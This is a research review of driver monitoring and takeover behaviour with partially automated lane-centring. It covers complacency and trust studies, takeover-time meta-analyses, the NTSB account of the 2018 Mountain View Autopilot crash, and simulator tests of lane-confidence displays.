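Applying the gauge results to cars is a large extrapolation. Even with the more reliable automation, participants faced two misses in ten minutes, or twelve an hour. If a lane-centring system failed silently once in 900 kilometres, a driver at 90 km/h would meet one failure in ten hours, which is 120 times rarer. The researchers suspected that complacency would still matter with automation that was 99% reliable or better, but they didn't test anything above 87.5%. The gauges were also separate from the manual jobs, whereas a driver who is watching the traffic will usually see the lane too.

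Another experiment in the 1992 report more closely resembles a car drifting out of its lane. At times the automation took over the joystick task for ten minutes and occasionally let the target drift slowly away. Participants had to report these drifts from memory afterwards, and reported only half. When the automation managed the fuel instead, they reported a quarter of its lapses. These figures are rough, because people may have noticed a drift and forgotten it, and only six people had each task automated. Participants showed no significant loss of skill when they went back to manual control, so ten minutes of automation may be too short to cause the decay that Bainbridge described.

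### Attention and trust

Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They explain complacency by how people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks shifts attention from the automated one to those they must do themselves. This is often sensible, and it does harm only when the automation fails. They found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice alone doesn't remove it. In some of the cases they reviewed, people looked straight at the relevant information and still missed what it meant, so keeping a driver's eyes on the road may not be enough.

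One difficulty with this account is that complacency is hard to identify. It means watching the automation less than its real reliability warrants, but drivers don't know how often their lane centring fails silently, so they can't work out how much watching it warrants. J3016 avoids the problem by requiring a Level 2 driver to watch all the time.

John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) argues that trust should be calibrated, meaning that it rises and falls with what the system can do. Too much trust leads to overreliance, and too little leads people to switch off something useful. But a driver's trust can be right on average and still be too high where the car is more likely to fail. Suppose a car holds its lane on 99% of stretches with clear lane markings but only 80% of stretches with roadworks, and one stretch in ten has roadworks. It succeeds on about 97% of stretches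 overall, so a driver who expects 97% everywhere trusts it far too much in roadworks.

Lee and See call the missing quality *resolution*, meaning how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A detector that gives every frame the same score also lacks resolution. A confidence display is partly meant to improve drivers' resolution by showing them that the system is doing worse on this stretch of road than on the last. That might correct what drivers believe about the system, but it wouldn't necessarily change where they look.

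### Keeping the driver's hands in the loop

Bainbridge described the problem as a paradox, because automation gives the operator a task that only someone actively in control can do. One way to avoid this is for the driver and the automation to share the steering.

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of dividing the steering in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, with as much interest in responsibility as in safety. The law still holds a Level 2 driver responsible, but earlier research suggests that as automation increases, people feel less that an action is their own and are then less ready to accept blame for the outcome.

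Twenty-four people aged 23 to 36 wore virtual-reality headsets and drove along a rural road at a fixed 50 km/h, overtaking slower vehicles. Under *haptic shared control*, the driver and the automation both turned the wheel, and the driver could feel the automation's force. Under *traded control*, the automation steered alone until the driver applied more than a slight force to the wheel, then gave the driver full control. It began to take the steering back after the driver had eased off for a second. In every automated trial, the car steered without warning towards a motorcyclist, as though it had not detected the rider.

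Drivers responded 1.33 standard deviations sooner under shared control than under traded control, and kept a somewhat larger margin from the motorcyclist. Part of the difference in response time may come from how the researchers measured it. Under shared control, they recorded a response when the driver's force first opposed the automation's, and under traded control, when the driver gained authority over the steering.

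Drivers who reacted more slowly tended to give higher ratings for having sufficient control, the opposite of what the researchers expected. A driver's sense of being in charge may therefore be a poor guide to how soon they would catch a failure. As expected, the more the driver and the automation pulled against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. Under traded control, drivers also tended to feel less responsible when there was more of this conflict, but that result comes from an exploratory analysis that didn't correct for the number of relationships tested.

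The study can't show whether shared control prevents complacency. Every automated trial lasted less than two minutes and included a failure, so participants had little chance to get used to a system that worked. The researchers had also told them that the automation might cause collisions. George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary evidence for their evaluation method.

### Where drivers look on real roads

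Drivers using Level 2 systems on public roads get used to a system that works, and they look away more. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando et al., 2021) analysed where drivers looked around 290 occasions on which they took over from Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. Glances away from the road were longer with Autopilot on than in manual driving. The most frequent were glances down or towards the centre screen that had nothing to do with driving, and 22% of these lasted more than two seconds, long enough to travel 50 metres at motorway speed. All of the takeovers were uneventful and made by choice, so the study doesn't show how many failures the drivers would have missed.

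Disengagement also grows over weeks. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan and colleagues (2021) filmed volunteers driving loaned cars. After a month, drivers using Volvo's Pilot Assist, which centres the car in its lane, were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. The group was small, but growing familiarity with a system that nearly always works explains this change better than vigilance decline, which happens within a single session.

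### Mountain View, March 2018

A fatal crash in California, which began with the car's tracking of lane lines, shows these problems together. The fullest account is *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

A 38-year-old software engineer was driving to work in a Tesla Model X with Autopilot on. In Mountain View, an exit lane splits off to the left of the motorway. Between the exit and the lane he was using is a *gore*, a paved triangle that widens towards a concrete barrier and isn't meant for traffic. White lines mark its two sides. Traffic had worn the right-hand line, which was also the left edge of his lane, along the first half of the gore, and the left-hand line was easier to see.

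| Time before impact | What the car did | What the driver did, and any alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 18 min 55 s | Autopilot began its last unbroken spell | |
| During that spell | Autopilot gave two visual alerts about hands off the wheel, one of which led to a chime | |
| 5.9 s (171 m away) | It steered left towards the gore | No detectable force on the wheel; no alert |
| 3.9 s (114 m away) | Now inside the gore with no car ahead, it began to accelerate from 100 km/h towards the set speed of 121 km/h | No response; no alert |
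| 0 s | It hit the barrier's crash cushion at 114 km/h | No braking or steering; no collision warning |

Investigators couldn't establish exactly why the car steered left. Tesla's engineers thought Autopilot had briefly lost its prediction of the lane line, or had picked out a stronger line on the left side of the gore, or both. The sun was low and slightly to the left, but it caused a person no more than mild discomfort, and investigators could readily see the lines. About 3.5 seconds before impact, with the car near the middle of the gore, the system found what the NTSB called a "right high-confidence lane line", according to GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash*. It was then tracking the lines on both sides of the gore as if they marked a lane.

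The alerts were all reminders to hold the wheel, not warnings about the lane. Autopilot timed them by how long it had detected no force from the driver's hands. In the conditions that morning, the first visual alert would come after three minutes without any force, the first chime 15 seconds later and a second chime ten seconds after that. When the car hit the barrier, Autopilot had detected no force for about six seconds. Over the whole trip, it had detected no force for 34.4% of the time it was on.

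The driver was probably playing a game on his phone. The game was in the foreground when the car crashed, and the phone's data use over the last eleven minutes was consistent with online play, although the logs can't show whether he was holding the phone. The logs show the game was also active on each of the four previous mornings, while he drove to work with Autopilot on.

Four days before the crash, he had texted a friend that Autopilot had "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". Car data from that day and from one morning in February show the system steering left at what appears to be this same gore. Both times his hands were on the wheel, and he corrected the steering within two seconds. On the day of the crash he had nearly six seconds. He had good reason not to trust Autopilot at that spot, whatever he believed about it in general, and he had shown that he could take over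 in time. But he was not paying attention at the right moment, which fits Parasuraman and Manzey's account better than an explanation based only on excessive trust.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Autopilot's limitations and the driver's failure to respond, which it attributed to distraction, likely from the game, and overreliance on Autopilot. It also found that the car's ineffective monitoring of the driver contributed to the crash, and that force on the steering wheel is a poor measure of attention. An earlier crash had wrecked the cushion in front of the barrier, and investigators thought the driver would most likely have survived if the state had repaired it. Vehicles had struck that cushion at least five times in the previous three years, so the danger at the site was not limited to automated cars.

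The NTSB also cited overreliance in its findings on three other Autopilot crashes between 2016 and 2019, two with lorries crossing the road and one with a parked fire engine. Crash investigations can't show how common overreliance is, because nobody investigates the drives where the driver corrects the steering in time.

### One more thing to watch

A confidence display might not have helped much in Mountain View. If Autopilot lost the line, the reading could have dropped as the car steered left, but it would probably have recovered by 3.5 seconds before impact, when the system detected a high-confidence line inside the gore. The dip would have lasted about 2.4 seconds, and a heavily smoothed display can take three seconds to turn amber. If Autopilot instead selected the stronger line, the reading might not have dropped at all. In either case, the driver would have had to look up from his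 phone to see the display.

Bainbridge argued in 1983 that operators won't watch a display of the values a process should have if the automation hardly ever fails. Checking the automation also takes effort. She cites an experiment in which a computer aid made overall performance worse because the operators kept making the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

She also argued that a computer able to work out the right values should be able to do the monitoring and sound the alarm. For lane centring, this would mean a chime when the score falls below some threshold, so the driver would not have to watch a gauge. The threshold is hard to choose, because a high one will set off the chime for many harmless dips and a low one will miss some serious ones. A display that shows the score itself leaves that judgement to the driver. But the score can be wrong too, so the driver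 still has to keep checking it against the road, and people do that kind of monitoring badly.

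## How long do drivers need, and how long does a lost lane leave them?

A driver who notices a falling gauge or hears a chime still has to look up, work out what is wrong and steer. Researchers have timed this in well over a hundred experiments, nearly all in driving simulators and mostly with an explicit takeover request. Far fewer experiments have tested what happens when the steering goes wrong without a request, which a Level 2 driver may face on a worn stretch of road.

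### Takeovers on request

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies at Level 2 and above, while earlier reviews had covered 25 at most. They measured takeover time from the takeover request, or from the critical event if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. Liang and colleagues report that the studies supplied 520 average times, which range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and have a mean of 2.72 seconds.

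The range is that wide mostly because researchers asked people to do different things. At the slow end, Politis and colleagues gave drivers a 60-second countdown, and the drivers took 19.8 seconds on average to take over. Near the fast end, people who only had to brake at a bright red stop sign took 0.87 seconds. Drivers who have a minute have no reason to hurry, so the 19.8-second average reflects when they chose to take over, which may be much later than they could have. Zhang and colleagues identify this difference between ability and motivation as a subject for new research.

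To find out what makes takeovers faster, they compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, looked for correlations across experiments, and then combined the two approaches in one statistical model. All three methods agreed that average takeover times are shorter when

- the situation is more urgent;
- the driver isn't holding a device or doing a visual task;
- the driver has already been through a takeover in the same experiment;
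- the request comes as a sound or vibration, and not only as a light or message.

Age had no consistent effect.

The last two items on that list are a problem for confidence displays. Most such displays are visual, which is the slower way to get a driver's attention. And participants in an experiment may face several takeovers in an hour, while a car's owner may go months without one. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, cite an estimate from the meta-analysis that drivers are about a second slower without an earlier takeover to learn from, which is a large delay when the average is 2.72 seconds.

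Averages also hide how long the slowest drivers take. *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a later talk by two members of the team (Martens and Zhang, 2020), points out that the meta-analysis pooled averages, so individual drivers could have taken much longer, and that collisions come from the slowest drivers. Conditions that slow the average driver also make takeover times vary more. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. A driver two standard deviations slower than average would need 8.0 seconds, and some drivers need even more because takeover times usually have a long tail on the slow side.

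Takeovers recorded in real cars appear much faster. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers and calculate an average time of 1.14 seconds. But the drivers were probably trained test drivers who were watching the road, so these times are a poor guide to how quickly someone watching a film would take over.

### What slows a driver down

The review by Liang and colleagues, first posted in July 2025 and published in June 2026, lists 23 factors that affect takeover time. It groups them into the demands of the takeover (road, traffic, weather and the automation's features) and the driver's capability (including age, habits, tiredness and workload). Many of the factors vary together, so it is hard to say how many seconds each one adds.

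Körber and colleagues tested drivers in light, medium and heavy traffic. Younger drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds to take back control in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. A phone conversation added only 0.18 seconds in light traffic and 0.14 in heavy. Older drivers were about as quick as younger ones, but in the experiment with readers, the older group took 0.7 seconds longer than the younger one. These mixed results fit the meta-analysis, which found no consistent effect of age.

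Much of this research has a limitation when applied to lane loss, because the typical takeover involves an obstacle. In all six experiments behind one widely used model of takeover times, two crashed vehicles blocked the lane, and the driver had to choose between braking and swerving. When a car loses track of its lane, the right response is usually simpler, because the driver only has to keep steering along the road. But no obstacle shows that the situation is urgent, so the driver has to notice a gap in the lane markings or a slight drift.

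### What drivers do with more time

Liang and colleagues tabulate eleven experiments on how the time budget affects takeover time, including those by Gold and colleagues (2013), Huang and Pitts (2022), Shahini and colleagues (2023) and Wu and colleagues (2024). The last column here is the time budget minus the average takeover time.

| Experiment | Time budgets (seconds) | Average takeover times (seconds) | Time left after takeover (seconds) |
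|---|---|---|---|
| Gold and colleagues | 5, 7 | 2.10, 2.89 | 2.9, 4.1 |
| Huang and Pitts | 4, 7 | 1.75, 1.79 | 2.3, 5.2 |
| Shahini and colleagues | 5, 8, 10 | 2.05, 2.45, 2.60 | 3.0, 5.6, 7.4 |
| Wu and colleagues | 3, 7, 11, 15 | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47, 3.08 | 0.9, 4.0, 7.5, 11.9 |

Drivers generally respond more slowly when they have more time, but they use only a small part of the extra. When Wu and colleagues raised the time budget from 3 to 11 seconds, drivers took 1.4 seconds longer to respond, which left them 6.6 more seconds to deal with the hazard.

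Liang and colleagues call this remaining time the *takeover buffer* when a designer plans it in advance. They propose that a car should predict how long its driver will need, add a buffer, and issue the request that far ahead. To estimate a good buffer, they subtracted the takeover times from the budgets recommended in the tabulated studies. The buffer averaged 6.00 seconds, more than twice the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds.

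That figure is less certain than it seems, because in eight of the eleven studies in their table, the recommended budget was the longest one the researchers had tried, or longer. If a team tests 4 and 7 seconds and recommends 7, we can't tell whether 9 would have been better. Wan and Wu tested budgets of up to 60 seconds and judged 10 acceptable, while older drivers in another experiment preferred 45 seconds to 15. The best budget also depends on how researchers judge a takeover. In work that Gruden and colleagues review, drivers reacted fastest with a budget of three seconds, but their takeovers were safest and least demanding with seven. Another team found that drivers understood the traffic around them best with 16 to 30 seconds.

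When a car loses its lane, it may not be able to choose how much time to give the driver. It can request a takeover ten seconds before a motorway exit that is on its map. But if the lane markings disappear, the earliest possible request depends on how far ahead the system can detect or predict their absence.

### Why a fast response can be a poor one

Drivers respond sooner when time is short, which can make a hurried takeover look good if only response time is measured. Li, Xuan and Li (2023), in *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior*, followed 40 simulator drivers through the whole manoeuvre. The car was travelling at 88 km/h when a voice said "Danger, take over", with a stationary vehicle across the lane three or five seconds ahead. Drivers had to press a button, steer around it, return to their lane and switch the automation back on.

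| Time budget and traffic | Until the button press (seconds) | From the button press until back in lane (seconds) | Until automation back on (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds, light | 1.10 | 6.9 | 2.9 |
| 3 seconds, light | 0.94 | 7.6 | 4.4 |
| 5 seconds, heavy | 1.03 | 8.8 | 4.5 |
| 3 seconds, heavy | 0.88 | 9.7 | 7.2 |

Drivers with the three-second budget pressed the button about 0.15 seconds sooner, then took longer over everything else. They also braked more often while avoiding the obstacle. In light traffic, they reversed the steering wheel 13.8 times a minute, compared with 8.9 with the longer budget. The most difficult takeovers would have ranked as the best if only the time to the button press had been measured.

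The later columns are imperfect measures of quality. In heavy traffic, a careful driver may have to wait for a gap before moving back, and drivers chose when to trust the automation again. The researchers also ended the run and deleted the data whenever a driver crashed, so the worst takeovers are missing, which probably makes the hurried conditions look better than they were.

What a driver was doing before taking over can also affect steering without much changing how quickly they respond. Gruden and colleagues describe an experiment by Choi and colleagues in which a mentally demanding task delayed drivers' lane changes, while a visual task made their steering less steady after the lane change.

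### One set of takeovers, two takeover times

These results can't be pooled into a single number, and an experiment by Peng, Chen and Chen (2022), in *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, shows why. Thirty people watched videos on a tablet while a simulated Level 3 car followed another vehicle along a straight motorway at 80 km/h. When a voice said "Please Takeover", they had to press a button and drive. Each person did this 18 times, in clear weather and light fog, at three following distances, and with the vehicle ahead holding its speed, braking moderately or braking hard.

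On average, people pressed the button 3.12 seconds after the request and made their first deliberate steering or pedal input 3.89 seconds after that. The takeover time would be 3.12 seconds by Zhang and colleagues' definition, which counts a button press, but about 7.0 seconds by Liang and colleagues' definition, which counts only the deliberate input.

The choice of definition can also change the conclusion. Drivers took almost the same average time to press the button whether the vehicle ahead held its speed or braked hard, which would suggest that urgency made no difference. But the interval between the button press and the first real input fell from 5.3 seconds to 2.7 when the vehicle braked hard, which is a large difference. This second measure can overstate how long drivers need, because a driver on a straight road behind a vehicle holding its speed can be fully in control while barely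 moving the wheel or pedals. One person took 21 seconds by this measure.

Drivers hit the vehicle ahead in 12 of the 360 runs in which it braked. Across all 360 runs, each extra second between pressing the button and the first real input raised the odds of coming within 1.5 seconds of a collision by 24%. The fog had no significant effect, but it was a weak test because drivers could see for 140 metres and the vehicle ahead was at most about 90 metres away when the request came.

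### How quickly a car leaves its lane

The time drivers need has to be compared with the time they have after the car loses track of its lane. The following figures illustrate the time available using simple geometry and are not measurements of any car.

Suppose a car 1.9 metres wide is centred in a lane 3.6 metres wide, which leaves (3.6 − 1.9) ÷ 2 = 0.85 metres on each side. The system loses the lane while the car is travelling at 30 metres a second (108 km/h), a little faster than in the earlier examples.

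On a straight road, the danger is a small error in heading. A car travelling at 30 metres a second with an error of one degree moves sideways at 30 × sin 1°, or 0.52 metres a second. It covers the 0.85 metres to the line in 0.85 ÷ 0.52, or about 1.6 seconds.

On a bend, the car may stop turning and go straight on while the road curves away. After t seconds at speed v, its distance from the centre of a lane with radius R is approximately:

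distance = v²t² ÷ 2R

For a gentle motorway curve with a radius of 1,000 metres, this gives 0.45t² metres. The distance reaches 0.85 metres after about 1.4 seconds. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

| What the car does | Time to lane crossing at 25 m/s | Time to lane crossing at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Drifts with a heading error of half a degree | 3.9 seconds | 3.2 seconds |
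| Drifts with a heading error of one degree | 1.9 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| Goes straight on at a bend of 2,000 m radius | 2.3 seconds | 1.9 seconds |
| Goes straight on at a bend of 1,000 m radius | 1.6 seconds | 1.4 seconds |
| Goes straight on at a bend of 500 m radius | 1.2 seconds | 1.0 second |

A real car might do better or worse. If the system freezes the steering wheel at its last angle, the car will follow a steady bend and drift off course only where the curve changes. If the car was already 30 centimetres off centre, towards the outside of the bend, it has that much less room.

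Still, a request at the moment of failure is too late for many drivers. If a driver took the average 2.72 seconds to respond on the 1,000-metre bend, the car would already be 3.3 metres off course, almost a full lane. A Level 3 system avoids this by continuing to steer after its request, while a Level 2 system relies on the driver already watching the road.

### When the steering fails without a warning

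Mole and colleagues tested people in close to that ideal state. Twenty staff and students at the University of Leeds, aged 20 to 32, sat in a fixed simulator with their hands resting on the wheel and watched an automated car follow a bend. Partway through each 15-second trial, the car silently began to turn a little too much or too little, and participants had to keep it within the road's edges by pulling a paddle and steering. Each completed 192 trials. The mildest faults would have taken almost 20 seconds to carry the car off the road, and the most severe just over two.

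The researchers judged each takeover by the time to lane crossing that remained when the driver pulled the paddle. Reaction time alone is hard to interpret, because a two-second response is comfortable if the drift would take ten seconds and useless if it would take 1.4. On average, the time left followed a straight line:

time left = 0.33 + 0.36 × time available when the steering failed

Their four main faults then work out as follows.

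| Time available when the steering failed | Average response | Time left at takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 seconds | 1.1 seconds | 1.1 seconds |
| 4.7 seconds | 2.7 seconds | 2.0 seconds |
| 7.1 seconds | 4.2 seconds | 2.9 seconds |
| 9.6 seconds | 5.8 seconds | 3.8 seconds |

For each extra second that a gentler fault allowed, drivers gained only about a third of a second of margin, because they responded later. One explanation is that people act once small errors have added up, which takes longer when the drift is slight. At the tar seam, the car may leave its lane slowly, which would give the driver more time but also make the drift harder to notice.

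In half the trials, participants also listened for target letters in a stream of speech and pressed a button when they heard one. This reduced their margin by only about a tenth of a second, although their eyes were on the road throughout. It also made their first steering correction about 12% smaller than without the task, given the same time left. A driver absorbed in a podcast may therefore respond slightly late and then steer too gently.

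Variation in the same person's responses from one trial to the next accounted for about 61% of the spread in the researchers' predictions, and differences between people for about 35%. A driver who has always taken back control in time may therefore still be slow the next time.

The car left the road only nine times in the experiment. To estimate what might happen elsewhere, Mole and colleagues used their results to simulate many drivers, and counted any takeover with less than half a second left as a lane exit. For a fault that allows two seconds, the model predicts exits in 1.3% of cases, or 4.4% when the driver is also listening for letters. When the researchers added one second for surprise, the figure rose above 75% in both of their road examples, a motorway bend and a tighter rural one.

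They call the original predictions a best case. Their participants had no traffic around them, knew that something would go wrong in every trial, had little to look at except the road, and were travelling at only 8 metres a second. The simulator may have slowed them down in one respect, since it lacked the movement and vehicle sounds that could have revealed the fault. The model also treats the car as a single point, so the 2.7 seconds in the motorway example is the time until the middle of the car reaches the line. The side of a 1.9-metre-wide car would reach it in about 1.9 seconds. In the rural example, the time drops from 1.6 seconds to 1.1.

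### The same failure with eyes off the road

The drivers in an earlier Leeds experiment had more to distract them. Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019), in *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers’ responses and glance patterns after silent automation*, put 30 regular drivers, average age 42, in a moving simulator on a three-lane motorway at 70 mph. Each driver experienced 12 silent failures, half on straights and half on curves of 1,000 metres radius. At each failure, the automation switched off and turned the steering wheel by 0.2 degrees, which the researchers chose because it was hard to detect. An icon on the dashboard also changed, but there was no chime.

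On one drive, participants read out words on roadside signs, which kept them looking ahead. On the other, they also had to find and touch upward-pointing arrows on a screen inside the car, with a score to beat. Every driver eventually noticed and responded to every failure, but with the arrows task they took significantly longer to take over and left the lane significantly more often.

The failures were probably gentle at first. As a rough estimate from standard steering geometry, a typical car on a straight road would take about five seconds or more to cross the line after a 0.2-degree turn of the wheel. This suggests that drivers who left the lane on a straight had missed a drift lasting several seconds. Mole and colleagues note that responses in this experiment were slower and more variable on straights than on curves, which fits their own finding that people respond late to gentle faults.

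Louw and colleagues told participants that their main goal was to beat their score on the arrows task and that they didn't need to look out for failures, whereas a Level 2 driver is required to do so. Some drivers behave like these participants anyway, but because the participants were following instructions, the result shows what distraction can do, not how often it happens. Participants also knew that failures would occur, and experienced one every few minutes.

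The arrows task changed how much drivers looked at the road overall and how they divided their glances between the road and the dashboard display of the automation's status. So putting information on a dashboard doesn't ensure that a busy driver sees it. Other researchers have used silent failures to test displays directly, including an Iowa team that showed drivers how well the car detected the lane lines and teams that overlaid graphics on the road.

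### How early a cue has to come

These results give a rough estimate of how much notice a driver needs. On the 1,000-metre bend at 30 metres a second, the driver has 1.4 seconds once the car stops turning. Mole and colleagues' participants took about 1.1 seconds to respond to the most severe of their four main faults, and the model includes an assumed half a second more for bringing the car back. The total of 1.6 seconds is slightly more than the bend allows, even for someone who is watching and expects a failure.

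| Driver | Time needed | Notice needed before the steering fails | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the road and expecting a failure | 1.6 seconds | 0.2 seconds | 6 metres |
| Watching the road but surprised (1 second more) | 2.6 seconds | 1.2 seconds | 36 metres |
| Surprised, and looking at a phone for the first 2 seconds | 4.6 seconds | 3.2 seconds | 96 metres |

The table adds average times from different experiments, so it understates what slow drivers need. A Level 3 driver needs much more time. The average takeover time of 2.7 seconds plus Liang and colleagues' six-second buffer comes to 8.7 seconds, during which the car travels about 260 metres.

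Suppose the camera can judge the lane lines reliably up to 80 metres ahead. If the car is travelling at 30 metres a second, the camera can give at most 2.7 seconds' notice that the lines are about to disappear. A moderately smoothed display might take 0.6 seconds of that to turn amber, leaving 2.1 seconds. This would be enough for the surprised driver who is watching the road, but not for the one looking at a phone. It would be far too little for a Level 3 driver watching a film, whose car would need a map or some way to keep steering without the lines.

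A display gives even less warning if it rates only the lane lines the car is currently passing. If its reading drops at the moment the steering fails, even the attentive driver on this bend sees the change too late. To be useful there, a cue has to describe the road ahead. It also has to reach drivers who are looking elsewhere, which makes sound or vibration a better choice than a light.

The cue must also direct the driver's eyes to the road. Mole and colleagues' participants were already looking there with their hands on the wheel, which is about the best state a cue could produce. A driver who responds to an amber light by studying the gauge is in a worse position. If a one-second glance delays the response by one second, that is the same delay that raised the predicted lane exits above 75%.

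## What happened when drivers were shown how well the car saw the lane lines?

A team at the University of Iowa tested a cue that meets some of these requirements. It came five seconds before the takeover request, and one version made a sound. The experiment is probably the most direct test so far of telling drivers how well the car can detect its lane. *Using Human-Machine Interfaces to Convey Feedback in Automated Vehicles* (Gaspar, Shull and colleagues, 2019) is the technical report for the sponsors, a US transport research centre and the parts maker Aisin. *Using Human–Machine Interfaces to Convey Feedback in Automated Driving* (Shull, Gaspar and colleagues, 2022) is the later journal article.

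### One drive with three dashboards

Sixty drivers aged 25 to 40 each spent about 40 minutes in a simulator with three large screens and the seat, wheel and pedals of a real car. The automation steered and controlled the speed along a rural motorway at 65 mph, or 29 metres a second, while the drivers answered trivia questions on a tablet to their right. To keep them answering, the researchers promised an extra $15 for a total score above 150, and in the end paid it to everyone.

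From time to time, the car lost a lane line and drifted towards the right-hand shoulder. What the driver saw on the dashboard depended on which of three groups the researchers had randomly put them in:

- The control group saw a green road icon for as long as the automation was on.
- The bar group also saw a full green confidence bar under the icon. As the automation began to lose a line, the right-hand line vanished from the icon, and the bar shrank and turned yellow.
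- The chime group saw the same bar and heard a chime when it turned yellow.

All three groups got the same takeover request, a red steering wheel icon with an audible warning. The request came late, when the car had drifted almost completely out of its lane. If the driver did nothing for six seconds after that, the simulator put the car back in the middle of the lane and the automation continued.

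| Event | How often | Control group | Bar and chime groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced failure | 6 | Green icon until the takeover request | Yellow bar for five seconds, then the takeover request |
| Silent failure | 2 | Green icon throughout | Full green bar throughout |
| False alarm | 4 | No such event | Yellow bar for five seconds, then full green again |

The bar turned yellow ten times, and a failure followed six of those times, so 60% of its warnings were right. It stayed green through two of the eight failures, so it warned of 75% of them. The bar was useful but flawed, and drivers had to find this out as they drove. It had only three states. Gaspar and colleagues call it "continuous", while Shull and colleagues use the more accurate "3-stage".

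### Quicker to look up, no quicker to steer

After the request, drivers in both groups with a bar looked up from the tablet sooner than the control group did. The evidence for this difference was stronger for the chime group (p = 0.0004) than for the bar group (p = 0.018), but those two groups did not differ significantly from each other. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the displays had no effect, and researchers usually treat anything below 0.05 as significant.

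The researchers measured takeover time from the request until the driver steered, braked or pressed the automation button. The chime group was faster than both the control group (p = 0.0085) and the bar group (p = 0.0026). Gaspar and colleagues write that takeovers were quicker overall with either bar, but they report no significant difference between the bar group and the control group. A large difference is unlikely, because the chime group's lead was statistically clearer over the bar group than over the control group. That would be odd if the bar group had been much faster than the control group.

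The statistics warrant some caution because the p-values seem inconsistent. The overall test for a difference in takeover time among the three groups was only just significant (p = 0.047). If one pair of groups differs at p = 0.0026, an ordinary overall test on the same data should give about 0.01 or less. The tests may have handled repeated takeovers differently. If the pairwise tests counted each driver's six takeovers as independent observations, they overstated the evidence. Gaspar and colleagues also give box plots but no averages, so it is hard to say how much time the chime saved.

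In the technical report, Gaspar and colleagues see a clear advantage for both kinds of bar. In the journal article, Shull and colleagues conclude only that feedback with sound "may improve" takeovers compared with visual feedback or none, which is the safer reading of the results.

Even the chime's advantage may not have brought the car back into its lane any sooner. The time until drivers first turned the wheel did not differ significantly between groups, and the control group appeared slightly faster. Gaspar and colleagues suggest that drivers with a bar were better prepared, while the control group grabbed the wheel by instinct. They also suggest that glancing at the instrument panel first could have delayed the steering, since their videos show drivers with a bar looking at it.

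This result matters because the car was drifting onto the shoulder, and pressing a button to switch off the automation counts as a takeover but doesn't correct the drift. The chime could have made drivers press the button sooner without making them correct the drift any sooner. Data on how far the car strayed would settle this, but Gaspar and colleagues report no result for sideways deviation, though they list it among their measures.

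### Five seconds of yellow

Drivers took over before the request 25 times, which Gaspar and colleagues treat as evidence that the drivers had noticed the failure. With 60 drivers and six announced failures each, that is 7% of 360 failures. They don't report how many of the 25 came from each group. If all of them came from the bar and chime groups, and those groups had 20 drivers each, the figure would be about 10% of 240. So in at least about nine in ten cases, the bar turned yellow and the driver did not take over during the next five seconds, in which the car covered 145 metres.

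That isn't necessarily a failure of the display. The bar went back to green by itself four times in ten, and in those cases taking over would have interrupted the automation unnecessarily. Looking up and waiting is a reasonable response to a yellow bar. More drivers in the chime group may have done this, because the groups differed in where they were looking when the request came. The difference was clearest between the chime and control groups.

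The takeover times are measured from the request, so they leave out the previous five seconds, when the bar was already yellow. Every driver who waited for the request took more than five seconds to take over after the bar turned yellow. A driver who took over before the request has no response time after it. If the researchers left those cases out of the averages, the averages exclude some of the best responses and make the bar look slightly less helpful than it was.

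Drivers in the control group reported more trust in the automation and more comfort with it, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The researchers suggest that the other groups' lower trust may have been better calibrated, since the automation was not perfect. This is plausible for a car that failed eight times in 40 minutes. But the bar and chime groups also had four false alarms that the control group didn't, and these could have lowered their trust without helping them judge when the steering would fail. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations with a single questionnaire at the end of the drive. They would have to ask drivers about different stretches of road.

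### The failures with a green dashboard

The two silent failures most resemble the tar seam case. The car drifted as far as it did in the announced failures, but drivers got no request to take over, and the bar stayed full in the bar and chime groups. If the driver didn't act within five seconds of the furthest drift, the simulator jerked the car back to the middle of the lane.

Only one of the 60 drivers recovered both failures in time. In 63 of the 120 cases, the driver looked up only after the car had jerked back, and in seven cases the driver took over at that point, when the danger had passed. Afterwards, the researchers asked drivers how likely they were to have taken control without an alert, on a scale from 1 (very likely) to 7 (very unlikely). The average answer was 3.88, slightly on the likely side of the midpoint.

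Gaspar and colleagues don't split the silent failures by group, and Shull and colleagues don't mention them in their abstract, so we can't tell whether a full green confidence bar made drivers worse at catching these failures than a plain green icon did. A split might not reveal much anyway, because almost every driver missed them, which left little room for the bar to make things worse. The trivia game kept drivers' eyes off the road so well that even the control group hardly monitored it. To detect overreliance on the bar, researchers would need an easier task or none, so that some drivers without a bar caught the drift.

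### When the tablet went dark

The researchers ran a second experiment during the same drive. Psychologists have found that people move their eyes to a new target sooner if the thing they were looking at disappears just before the target appears, which is called the *gap effect*. In three of the six announced failures, the researchers therefore turned the trivia screen black 0.3 seconds before the request.

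Drivers looked up sooner when the screen went black (p = 0.0003), as the researchers had expected. But they took longer on average to take over (p = 0.003), even though the black screen kept them from finishing a trivia question before responding. Some drivers did finish one when the screen stayed on, and these cases account for many of the slowest times. Drivers also seemed slower to steer when the screen went black, although that difference missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.076).

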